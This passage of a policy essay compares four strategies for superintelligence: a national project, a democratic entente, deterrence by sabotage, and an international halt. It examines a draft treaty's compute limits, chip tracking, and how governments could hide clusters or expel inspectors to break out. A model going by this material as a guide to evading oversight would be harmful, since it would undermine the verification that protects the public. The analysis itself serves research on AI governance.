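When $c$ is 10%, $r$ has to be about 94%. That is a lot to expect of a rival, but inspections can lower the required figure. If inspectors catch a Chinese breakout early, the United States can start building again with most of its lead, and the failed halt might leave it only 5% worse off than if it had built at once.

| Chance of losing control | Chance that China keeps the halt must exceed: without inspections | With early detection |
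|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 47% |
| 50% | 47% | 5% |
| 99% | 1% | under 0.1% |

The Statement's weaker premise is enough to prefer a halt that everyone keeps, but a government that accepts only that premise would need good verification before risking one. Someone who accepts the book's premise would stop building even if China was almost certain to continue. But on that premise everyone would still die if China did continue, so the book's case for a halt depends just as much on other countries stopping too.

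Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably reach the current frontier in a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to agree first and then bring in everyone else.

### The draft agreement

MIRI published its draft in November 2025 and an informal summary in May 2026. In the conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues present the draft as an example of what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice.

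The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. The Council would act only by unanimous agreement, and either country could veto the decisions of a technical body that ran the system from day to day. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier draft that accompanies the book online, instead has a council of fifteen that decides by majority, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. The later draft starts with fewer countries to suit the two governments that matter most.

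Its main limits concern training, which developers measure in floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ operations | No approval or monitoring |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine |
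| Above $10^{23}$, to improve a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The upper limit on training computation is well below what leading developers already use. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$. People could keep using those models but couldn't improve them much.

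The draft also presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove a developer's intent or judge a model's capabilities. This makes the limits a much clearer red line than the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to watch for.

To enforce limits on training, governments have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals own that many. The book favours a lower limit of eight, according to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*.

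Scher and colleagues chose 16 because of how long illegal training would take. Running efficiently, 16 H100s perform about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ useful operations per second. At that rate, they would reach $10^{22}$ operations in 7.3 days, so someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could easily train a small model. Reaching the main limit of $10^{24}$ would take two years.

New chips are easier to track because their production depends on a few companies. MIRI's *Summary* notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Inspectors would watch the factories and approve sales. Inside the monitored data centres, they would check whether chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. A facility that couldn't show what its chips were doing would have to shut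 down.

The agreement would also restrict research on better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training over many sites. The technical body would monitor some of this work and ban the rest. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments could interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies to check on other countries.

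Countries that refused to join would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. These attacks would be sabotage, as in the deterrence strategy, but the attackers would have to explain themselves publicly, avoid collateral harm and stop when the project stopped.

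### When training needs fewer chips

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do than how many operations their training takes, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it exists. Inspectors can count operations, although researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer of them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how quickly this happens. They combined results from 38 tests to put 179 models on one scale of capability. By comparing models of different sizes that developers had trained in the same way, they found that multiplying the operations by $e$, or about 2.7, raises capability by 0.168 units. Then they looked at how much frontier models improved for reasons other than extra computing, and got 0.297 units a year. The operations needed for a given capability therefore fall each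 year by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{0.297}{0.168}\right) \approx 6.$$

A result that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take $10^{26}/6^t$ after $t$ years. It falls to the draft's limit of $10^{24}$ when

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 6} \approx 2.6 \text{ years}.$$

After that, a country could match today's $10^{26}$ FLOP models while staying within the limit, provided inspectors approved its methods. Another 2.6 years would bring the requirement down to $10^{22}$ FLOP, which 16 chips can reach in a week without inspectors present. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold progress a year, at which the limit would last 4.2 years instead of 2.6.

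*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that better chips also increase computing per dollar about 1.3-fold each year. Together with a sixfold gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of a given capability nearly eightfold each year.

The technical body could respond by lowering the limit sixfold every year. Inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and don't think anyone should, so their agreement restricts research. They say they aren't excited about these restrictions, but they think a halt can't last without them.

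The restrictions would have to work extremely well. MIRI wants a halt that can last for decades. For a hundredfold margin to last 30 years, efficiency can improve by only about 17% a year ($100^{1/30} \approx 1.17$), instead of sixfold. One good idea could use up much of that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which is almost 13 years of progress at 17% a year.

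However, the sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to 50-fold a year, depending on which family of models they used to measure the effect of computing. At 50-fold, the limit would fail after about 14 months. They also had to assume that new methods help small training runs as much as large ones, which may be wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations do little for small runs and help only large ones. In his made-up example, a method saves 10% at $10^{20}$ operations but makes training four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. If most progress is like this, someone with a small hidden cluster will gain less from published research than the sixfold figure suggests, and the limit will last longer.

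News from Anthropic in December 2026 points the other way. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, discussed the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. Some models took considerably fewer, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). It also reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that progress may speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger.

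If a frontier model took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, later models could match it within the draft's limit after 1.9 years of sixfold annual progress. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN called Anthropic's figures really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models may well be exceptions that took more than $10^{26}$ operations.

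Nesov is right that the limit has to be below the level where danger starts, which could be well above today's frontier. But nobody knows where that level is, which is partly why Scher and colleagues set the limit low. Anthropic's figures make their limit look less overcautious than it did in 2025.

A limit based on pretraining loss might stay useful for longer than one based on the number of operations used in training. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed such a limit in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A more efficient pretraining method would lower the loss, so the improvement would count towards the limit even if the method used fewer operations. Kaplan objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital reports that Claude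 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might make alignment harder.

### Secret projects and open defiance

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

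A government that wanted to cheat might therefore hide about 1,600 chips, which would have cost $50 million in 2025. Those chips could perform $10^{24}$ operations in a week, but would need two years for $10^{26}$. The plan is unattractive if inspectors or spies have a reasonable chance of finding the site in that time. But after 2.6 years of sixfold annual gains in efficiency, the same site could do the equivalent of that two-year run in a week. An agreement therefore relies less on finding every chip if it restricts research more effectively.

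Inspections also have a political weakness. Any member could ask for a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but the Executive Council would have to approve it, and the Council acts only by consensus. Unless a final text made an exception, China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the treaty that accompanies the book, a majority would decide. Either country could treat a veto as a sign of guilt. The draft commits both to keep spying on each other, so they would still have intelligence after a veto, but they would be arguing over secret evidence in the middle of a crisis.

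Auditors could also check what companies do with the chips they have declared. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that each AI company log every job its chips run, so that auditors can tell how much computing goes to making models more capable. Dean and Larsen think the basic method is too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. That may be good enough for coordinated pacing, but a halt needs far more precision. If auditors lost track of 6% of a million H100s, the missing chips could perform $10^{26}$ operations in about 20 days.

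Inspectors can't stop a government from expelling them. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform $10^{26}$ operations in less than 12 days. The draft gives a government accused of cheating five days to answer. It requires members to give a year's notice before leaving, so that the others can make sure the departing country can't build superintelligence, but a country planning a breakout would ignore this requirement.

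Scher and colleagues admit that keeping the chips may let a country break out of the agreement too quickly. They write that if governments destroyed the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep both so that people could go on using existing AI, which makes the agreement easier to accept. Gathering the chips in known places also makes them easier to disable. Because breakout could be quick, this version works only if other countries are willing to act within days, and it shares some of the problems of deterrence by sabotage.

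Breaking out would still be harder than the 12 days suggest. One large training run may not produce a superintelligence, and a government that had obeyed the research restrictions for ten years would be starting with ten-year-old methods. A country that had been doing secret research all along would be much more dangerous. This is another reason the restrictions on research matter at least as much as the limits on training.

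### A halt that only some countries keep

Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause unilaterally because it thought that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would lead. The same objection applies to countries. In the example with a 10% chance of losing control, a Chinese superintelligence was worth 18 to the American official. If China were less careful and had a 40% chance of losing control, its superintelligence would be worth only 12, so an American halt that China ignored would be even worse than in the original example.

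Scher and colleagues agree that little is achieved if only the cautious stop, so they want a global agreement. They would build up to it in stages, so that neither the United States nor China gives up its lead before it can check on the other. The two countries would begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking their own chips. Then they would set up direct lines between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would test verification methods together while negotiating limits, and the ban would begin only after that.

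This is a sensible answer if there is time for it. The 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, followed nine years of on-and-off negotiation. Scher and colleagues also say that governments have to stop before anyone trains an AI that can automate much of AI research. Once such a model exists, people can use it to find better algorithms without training anything larger, so governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't attempt that. Since Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's new code by May 2026, negotiators who start with this draft may find that it covers too little.

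A short timeline therefore makes a halt more urgent and less feasible. Governments could skip some of the stages in an emergency, but they would then have to stop before they could verify that anyone else had. In the example, a government that put the risk at 10% would do this only if it was 94% confident that its rival would stop too, while one that put the risk at 99% would stop immediately.

### Power and lost benefits

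An agency that tracks chips, watches researchers and can authorise military attacks might become oppressive. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think the present course is more dangerous because, if somebody builds a superintelligence that obeys orders, perhaps one to ten people will control it, with little public oversight. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow and transparent, and point out that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

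The comparison with a private superintelligence is fair for someone who thinks superintelligence is close and controllable, but for someone who thinks it is far off, the surveillance would start now to prevent a danger that might be decades away. The Executive Council would also give Washington and Beijing authority over an important technology everywhere. Neither could outvote the other, and other countries would have no vote unless the two invited them. A fifteen-member council would spread that power more widely, but Washington and Beijing would have to accept that other countries could outvote them on their own security.

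A halt would also deprive people of any benefits better AI could have brought. The agreement would let them keep using existing models and would exempt narrow systems in areas such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues still list lost AI capabilities and losses to industry and financial markets among the agreement's drawbacks. Asterisk describes a harsher view, common in mainstream AI safety organisations, that the book's policies are impossible to implement and would wreck the global economy.

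A higher risk of losing control can justify a longer halt. On the scale used earlier, suppose each year of waiting loses half a point out of 100, because people die of diseases that a safe superintelligence could have cured, or stay poor for longer. A halt that reduces the chance of losing control from 10% to 5% gains five points, which justifies waiting up to ten years. Reducing it from 99% to 5% gains 94 points, which justifies up to 188 years. People who accept the book's premise can therefore dismiss almost any loss of benefits. Someone who signed the Statement because of a 10% risk can't, and should ask how much each further year of the halt reduces that risk.

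### Ending the halt

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, but the draft doesn't set a date. Alignment researchers might need a record of solving problems over several years, and wide agreement that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments might also need strong controls against misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. The conditions don't include the public approval that the Statement calls for.

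These conditions may be hard to meet during the halt. Researchers can't show that their methods work on more capable systems without testing them on such systems, which the agreement bans anyone from building. The technical body could permit larger training runs for safety evaluations, but each exception would create the kind of AI that the halt is meant to prevent. And because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could prolong the halt after everyone else thought the conditions had been met. A country that was behind in AI research might have good reasons to do so.

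Some people hope for a much shorter pause, in which AI systems do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and that more capable ones may not be trustworthy enough to work on it. They don't rule the plan out, but they think it would be irresponsible to bet everything on it. They also think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short.

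Scher and colleagues want an agreement that can last for decades because leaders who prepare for a long halt can always shorten it. But a longer halt also gives someone more time to cheat. They concede that leaders might have to choose between letting a secret project build superintelligence first and ending the halt to build it themselves. Aschenbrenner thinks leaders already face much the same choice.

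## Where the four positions disagree

Setting the four strategies side by side makes it easier to see which premises divide them.

The table restates each of the seven questions as a premise. A premise is "required" if the recommendation fails without it, "helpful" if it strengthens the recommendation, "irrelevant" if it makes little difference, and "denied" if the argument assumes the opposite.

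| Premise | National project | Democratic entente | MAIM | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How soon? Superintelligence may be only years away. | Helpful: makes the project urgent, but a later date would mostly postpone it | Required: chip controls work for only a few years | Helpful: AI projects may be harder to attack later | Helpful: makes a halt urgent, though harder to arrange |
| 2. How hard is alignment? It needs at most a year or two of extra work. | Required: the lead buys only months | Required: the lead buys a year or two at most | Irrelevant: rivals fear the project whether it works or fails | Denied: the research may take decades |
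| 3. Who leads? The United States can get and keep a long lead. | Required: the lead pays for safety work | Required: it pays for caution and gives bargaining power | Denied: rivals would sabotage a leader who was pulling away | Helpful: the leader can pause briefly while others join |
| 4. What does a lead buy? A long enough lead brings dominance. | Required: otherwise coming second is survivable | Helpful: raises the stakes, but AI-powered repression is a danger anyway | Helpful: fear of losing control could prompt the same threats | Irrelevant: nobody can dominate others with a system they can't control |
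| 5. Would rivals reciprocate? They would match a stop, and others could check. | Denied: not until one side has won | Denied: autocracies would carry on | Helpful: inspections steady the standoff, but it can begin without them | Required: a halt fails if only some countries keep it |
| 6. Can states attack AI projects? Rivals can find and damage them. | Denied: the project has to withstand spies and saboteurs | Denied: the lead has to last long enough to use | Required: otherwise the threat is empty | Helpful: members can stop a cheat by force |
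| 7. Which is worse? A rival's victory is bad enough to justify some risk of losing control. | Required: otherwise there is no reason to race | Required: otherwise democracies could wait | Irrelevant: the threats apply to both dangers | Denied: the risk is too high, and nobody would win |

Some of these marks are debatable. The halt column follows MIRI, but someone could sign the Statement on Superintelligence without taking a position on how hard alignment is. The entente column describes Amodei's original proposal. Anthropic has since asked for ways to slow down together, which makes its denial of the fifth premise less firm.

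### Agreement behind the rhetoric

None of the four positions denies the premises about timing and dominance, but their proponents can be scathing about each other's proposals. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the pessimists' proposals "naive and unworkable". Barnett and Scher call the alternatives to a halt "reckless and dangerous". In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) dismiss a moratorium as "aspirational, but not a viable plan". The forum post *Superintelligence Strategy a Pragmatic Path to Doom* questions that claim.

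Aschenbrenner gives the pessimists "a lot of credit for their prescience" about AGI, and expects superintelligence by the end of the decade. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. Barnett and Scher give the widest range, expecting AI that could cause a catastrophe to arrive in the coming years or decades, possibly in the 2020s.

On dominance, Barnett and Scher assume that a national project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, but that doing so would not be trivially easy. They are less confident than Aschenbrenner, but their view is compatible with his. They reject the project because they think the United States would probably lose control of its superintelligence before it could use the advantage.

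Aschenbrenner shares much of the prediction behind MAIM. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, he writes that countries will have a big incentive to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before the enemy gains a permanent lead. He would offer China a deal once American victory was clear, partly to avoid a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. He treats such attacks as something to survive, while Hendrycks and his co-authors want to use the threat of them to keep the peace.

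All four also dislike a close race. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic fear that it would squeeze out safety work, and conclude that the United States should get further ahead. Barnett and Scher argue that developers who are racing can solve only the easiest safety problems, because it takes time to notice a problem and solve it. They conclude that everyone should stop.

### Changing one premise at a time

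Aschenbrenner's recommendation to build superintelligence first depends on how long alignment takes. In *Situational Awareness*, he says developers will need extremely high confidence in their alignment methods before each tenfold increase in the scale of their systems. If he came to believe that alignment takes twenty years, his recommendation would reverse, because developers with a two-year lead would have to abandon either that standard or the race. An estimate of three years would only weaken his case, since a longer lead might still cover the delay.

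He wouldn't necessarily support a halt, because believing that alignment takes twenty years wouldn't tell him whether China would comply with one. If Chinese leaders came to believe the same thing, they would have less to gain by cheating, but that is a second change. Without it, he would have reason not to finish the project but still wouldn't trust a treaty.

Barnett and Scher suggest that a version of the project might survive if the government aimed for one specific strategic capability instead of superintelligence. For example, it could use AI workers about as capable as people to build an economic advantage, without making the systems any smarter. This would also reduce the risk of losing control, but it might not produce the dominance that Aschenbrenner thinks the United States needs.

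The project's leaders would first have to discover that alignment was hard. Barnett and Scher propose looking at easier versions of the problem. They argue that if developers can't stop users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, the developers will probably also fail to give it more complicated safety properties. Aschenbrenner expects the evidence to be ambiguous, with measurements that look acceptable and a few warning signs. A leader who feared China could decide that such evidence justified continuing.

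If MIRI's researchers became convinced that six months of careful work would solve alignment, they would no longer have a case for a halt lasting decades. They would also have to give up the premise that nobody wins a race, because whoever built a superintelligence could then control it, and who built it would matter a great deal.

Barnett and Scher would still have reasons to propose an Off Switch. They argue that the ability to monitor and stop AI projects would also help against terrorism and geopolitical upheaval, so people who aren't worried about alignment should want it too. They also list a failure in which alignment is easy but developers rush and get it wrong. A MIRI researcher who changed their mind only about how hard alignment is might therefore support a verified six-month slowdown. They would have to change other premises to agree with Aschenbrenner, because they would still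 expect a national project to risk war and a seizure of power.

How the entente would respond to losing its lead depends on why it lost it. If Chinese companies had caught up by smuggling chips and copying American models, Amodei would recommend tighter controls, as he does already. But if no policy could keep China more than a few weeks behind, the coalition would have no spare time for safety work and much less bargaining power. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are only months behind, and democracies get no security advantage from AI despite having developed it first.

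Without a lead in models, democracies could still follow parts of the strategy. They could limit surveillance at home, as Amodei proposes, and share AI's benefits with allies. They could also compete through faster adoption and lower prices, as Anthropic fears China will. But none of this would give their developers more time for alignment, which would require an agreement with an equally capable rival. On safety, the recommendation would therefore change from keeping a lead to coordinated pacing.

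Hiding a project undermines MAIM more than hardening it does. If China can see an American data centre but can't easily damage it, it can still threaten other things the United States values, although that form of deterrence is more dangerous. If China can't find the project at all, it doesn't know when to threaten or what to attack, and MAIM fails.

Cutting off the supply of chips is one possible way to avoid both problems. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. That would hurt a project that was still growing, wherever its data centres were, but would do little against one that already had enough chips.

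They also expect that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. So if projects disappeared underground, states could still fight over superintelligence, as predicted, but the plan to keep the fighting limited could fail.

States could agree to keep their projects vulnerable. Barnett and Scher raise the idea of banning data centres in bunkers and submarines. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972 by limiting missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. But each government would have to trust its rival to keep the ban, or inspect for violations. MAIM would then require the fifth premise, which the table lists as only helpful to it.

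### Two years or twenty

Even if an intelligence explosion is twenty years away, it could still last only a few months. Governments would have more time to prepare, but no more time to react once it began, so a later date changes some of the four strategies less than one might expect.

If superintelligence were two years away, Aschenbrenner's project would have to start at once, with whatever chips, buildings and power plants it could get. With twenty years, the government could first replace suspect components and train its officials. In *Situational Awareness*, he accepts that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly, but he says regulation couldn't keep up with an intelligence explosion. If one were due in year nineteen, his reasons for a project would apply again as it approached. The harder problem would be keeping a lead, because China would have two decades to build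 its own chips and recruit spies.

A long timeline weakens the entente strategy most. Over two years, export controls could matter a great deal, though the coalition would have little time to recruit members. Over twenty years, China would have learned to make the chips long before they gave anyone a decisive advantage. Amodei's concern about repression would still apply, but democracies would need some other source of advantage in place of export controls, such as better research or a larger market.

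MAIM could begin quickly because it needs no treaty, and today's data centres are large and exposed. On a two-year timeline, however, rivals would be working out their escalation ladder during a crisis. Twenty years would give them time to discuss it, but also to bury their data centres. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage is possible, since each side could learn to block the methods used against it until none were left. Hendrycks and Khoja intend MAIM to last only some years, so on a twenty-year timeline it could work as a first stage but probably not as the whole strategy.

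The case for a halt depends less on when catastrophic AI arrives than its urgent tone suggests. Barnett and Scher assume that it will arrive within "years to decades, rather than centuries", so they already plan for the possibility that it is twenty years away. Two years might be enough time for an emergency stop, but hardly enough to build and test an inspection system. In twenty years, governments could negotiate properly, and researchers might solve alignment before a halt became necessary.

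Enforcement could get harder in the meantime, as better algorithms let people do dangerous things with chips they already own. Barnett and Scher note that it might not, because new ideas may become harder to find or the best ones may stay inside a few secretive companies. They would build the Off Switch early on either timeline, but could wait longer to use it if superintelligence were twenty years away.

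### How MIRI rates its rivals

Unusually for this debate, Barnett and Scher list their own cruxes, the assumptions that would change their predictions and plans if substantially wrong. Most have a counterpart in the table. They assume that alignment is hard, that AI would go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than a decade, and that the world could agree on a long halt and enforce it. They also assume that the American and Chinese governments will come to take advanced AI seriously, and that China might threaten war if it saw the United States trying to become dominant.

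Barnett and Scher also doubt that defensive technology can keep up with AI-enabled weapons, especially biological ones, a crux that the table omits. Someone who disagreed might reject all four strategies in favour of defensive acceleration, which means letting many companies and countries develop powerful AI while investing heavily in defence. Barnett and Scher consider this reckless because defenders would need to succeed against every serious weapon, and threats of retaliation wouldn't deter a suicidal terrorist.

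They use their own judgement to rate four scenarios for the risks of loss of control, misuse, war and bad lock-in, which means getting stuck with something like a permanent global dictatorship. They rate a halt medium for lock-in and low for the other risks. A national project gets a low rating for misuse and high ratings for the rest. Deterrence by sabotage gets a high rating for war, low for misuse and medium for the other two. They rate the fourth scenario, a continuation of today's light regulation, high for loss of control and misuse and medium for war and lock-in.

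These ratings assume that MIRI is right about alignment. If alignment took six months and the United States had a two-year lead, the national project would no longer deserve a high rating for loss of control. Its ratings for war and lock-in could stay high. Lock-in might become a bigger worry, because the government would have a superintelligence it could control.

The ratings for a halt also apply to one that governments have already agreed to and are keeping. Barnett and Scher mention separately that a halt would be difficult to implement. A reader who gave a halt only a one-in-four chance of holding would also need to consider the three-in-four chance that some country breaks the agreement and the rest start racing again from a worse position. The same applies to the rival strategies, since a national project that falls behind China exposes the world to different dangers from one that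 succeeds.

Barnett and Scher don't rate Amodei's strategy separately. They base their national project on both Aschenbrenner and Amodei, although Amodei wants private companies to build the AI, and elsewhere they say a story like his could play out under light regulation. As a national project, his strategy would be rated high for risk of war and low for misuse, while under light regulation it would be rated medium for war and high for misuse. Neither category fits well, because Amodei now wants a regulator that can block dangerous models but doesn't want the government to take over the companies. The rating for loss of control is high in both categories, since it comes from the premise about alignment and hardly depends on who is in charge.

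### Facts, predictions and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as how well a bunker hides the heat from a data centre or how quickly algorithms improve. Engineers and researchers could in principle settle these by measurement, though perhaps not before the people who disagree have to act.

The difficulty of alignment, by contrast, partly depends on what people do. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if countries were willing to coordinate and invested heavily in safety. He calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, the probability of losing control would differ between a halt and a race, so a single estimate can't be used to compare all four strategies. Someone could think alignment tractable under a halt but hopeless in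 a race.

The positions also disagree about whether China would match a halt if inspectors could verify it, whether China would attack a project that was pulling ahead, and whether an American president would give up six months of a lead. Past behaviour is a limited guide, partly because the forecasts can influence the outcome. If the US expects China to race and launches a crash project, China may race in response. Barnett and Scher think private development under light regulation would alarm China less than an openly military project.

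Aschenbrenner wants to plan for an all-out Chinese effort, but he doesn't claim to know what the Chinese Communist Party intends. He allows in *Situational Awareness* that it might behave responsibly with superintelligence, but argues that the United States shouldn't count on that. Someone who gave the same odds of Chinese restraint could still favour a treaty if they thought being wrong about China would be less terrible than losing control of AI.

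That difference is about values. Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest danger from AI. He worries more about destructive wars and new weapons, and fears that authoritarians could use superintelligence to rule for billions of years. Barnett and Scher also count permanent authoritarian rule as a catastrophe, but don't say how it compares with extinction. Their argument depends little on that comparison, because they expect a race to end in extinction whichever country is ahead.

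How bad a dictatorship would be compared with extinction matters much more when the risks are moderate. Suppose two officials agree that racing carries a 20% chance of extinction and would prevent a rival's dictatorship. They also agree that a halt carries a 5% chance of extinction and a 25% chance that a rival cheats and sets up a permanent dictatorship. One official thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, sees a 30% chance of catastrophe from halting, and prefers to race. The other thinks the dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction, which makes halting equivalent to a 17.5% chance of extinction. That official prefers to halt, and sharing intelligence would not settle the disagreement because they already agree on the risks.

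The disagreement about sabotage is also moral. Rehman and his RAND colleagues call a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotaging it can be self-defence. Chinese and American officials could agree about what an attack would achieve and still disagree about which side was the aggressor.

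### What can go together

Whether a government planned to race, deter or stop, it would want to start by protecting models from theft, locating advanced chips and measuring what its rivals can do. Barnett and Scher say that export controls and better security would help the United States keep a lead and would also make a later halt easier to enforce. But tight security is in tension with MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to see and sabotage each other's projects.

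Deterrence could lead to a halt. Barnett and Scher think states could make the standoff more stable by letting each other monitor their projects, much as the Treaty on Open Skies let countries fly over each other's territory to watch military activity. States could also dismantle some data centres and chip factories so that nobody could reach superintelligence quickly. These steps would put in place much of what a halt requires, though states would have taken them more out of suspicion than trust. Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a natural path towards cooperation, but they would let AI development continue short of the red lines. Barnett and Scher warn that two countries that no longer feared each other might still rush to superintelligence for the money.

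Barnett and Scher imagine that a halt could be followed by a joint project, with countries developing AI slowly together once researchers understood it well enough. They might do this in a laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. Aschenbrenner puts an American-led project first and restrictions on everyone else afterwards. He and MIRI both expect international rules to be necessary eventually, so much of their disagreement is over whether the rules have to come before superintelligence.

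The United States could also begin with a national project and later switch to a halt. The project would bring American developers together, leaving fewer of them to stop, and Barnett and Scher suggest that it could turn to designing the technology for enforcing a halt. But by then it might have frightened China into a crash programme of its own. A country that began with a halt and later decided to race might already have lost its lead.

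Changing course would also require a project's leaders to decide that their own strategy was too dangerous, persuade rivals who had spent years trying to catch them, and possibly give up their power. Barnett and Scher want to work out in advance who could make that decision and how to give them a reason to make it.

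## Models that turn premises into a strategy

Several researchers have tried to derive a strategy from premises more systematically. They pick a few premises, give each a scale or number, and work out which strategy follows.

### A grid of timelines and difficulty

The simplest model is a grid that three AI governance researchers published in December 2024. One axis is the time until transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy. They divide it into short (under five years), medium (five to twenty years) and long (over twenty years). The other axis rates the difficulty of alignment from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, developers can align advanced systems with existing methods, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers. At levels 4 to 7, they need experimental techniques, such as looking inside a model for signs of deception. At levels 8 to 10, they need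 fundamentally new approaches, or no approach works.

The researchers then ask which of three strategies suits each combination. Cooperative development is defensive acceleration under regulation, in which many developers build AI alongside defences. Under strategic advantage, one country or a small alliance develops advanced AI first, as Aschenbrenner recommends. A global moratorium stops or greatly slows the most advanced AI work everywhere.

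Cooperative development does best when alignment is easy and there is plenty of time. If there is enough time, the researchers prefer it however hard alignment is, because safer kinds of AI may appear and a campaign for a ban would be premature. On very short timelines they rule it out because the temptation to race would be too strong. Strategic advantage does best when timelines are short and alignment is easy or moderately hard. At difficulty levels 5 and 6, they also prefer it on somewhat longer timelines, because they doubt that regulated companies would be rigorous enough. At level 8 and above, with less than about ten years to go, they favour a moratorium. They also lean towards one if transformative AI is extremely close, even if alignment is easy, because nobody would have had time to prepare for misuse. Their analysis therefore gives some support to both strategic advantage and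 a moratorium when alignment is easy and transformative AI is only a year away.

The grid assumes that governments could carry out any of the three strategies, and that the reader starts out indifferent between them. The researchers admit that the second assumption is unrealistic. They also think that getting cooperative development adopted would be easiest and getting a moratorium adopted would be hardest, but this ranking doesn't affect the grid. A moratorium result in the grid means only that a moratorium would be best if the world agreed to one.

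A critic objected that people have to choose a strategy without knowing how hard alignment is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that transformative AI is three years away, with an 80% chance that alignment is easy and a 20% chance that it is very hard. A successful race scores 100, a loss of control scores zero, and a moratorium that holds scores 90 because the benefits arrive later. Racing then scores 80 on average and the moratorium 90, so the moratorium is the better choice, even though alignment is probably easy and racing is the grid's recommended strategy for easy alignment.

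The researchers conceded much of this, saying that the grid shows what is best for someone who is certain of both quantities, and that a version using probabilities would likely favour a moratorium more strongly. But they warned that a half-successful moratorium could be the worst result, because careful developers would lose their lead and someone else would build the dangerous system. If the moratorium in the example has an even chance of failing, and a failed one is worth 60, its average value drops to 75, again below the value of racing. So the assumption that every strategy is feasible can matter as much as the assumption that people know how hard alignment is.

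### The game behind the case for racing

The grid has no place for a rival's decisions. Game theory does, because it studies choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses.

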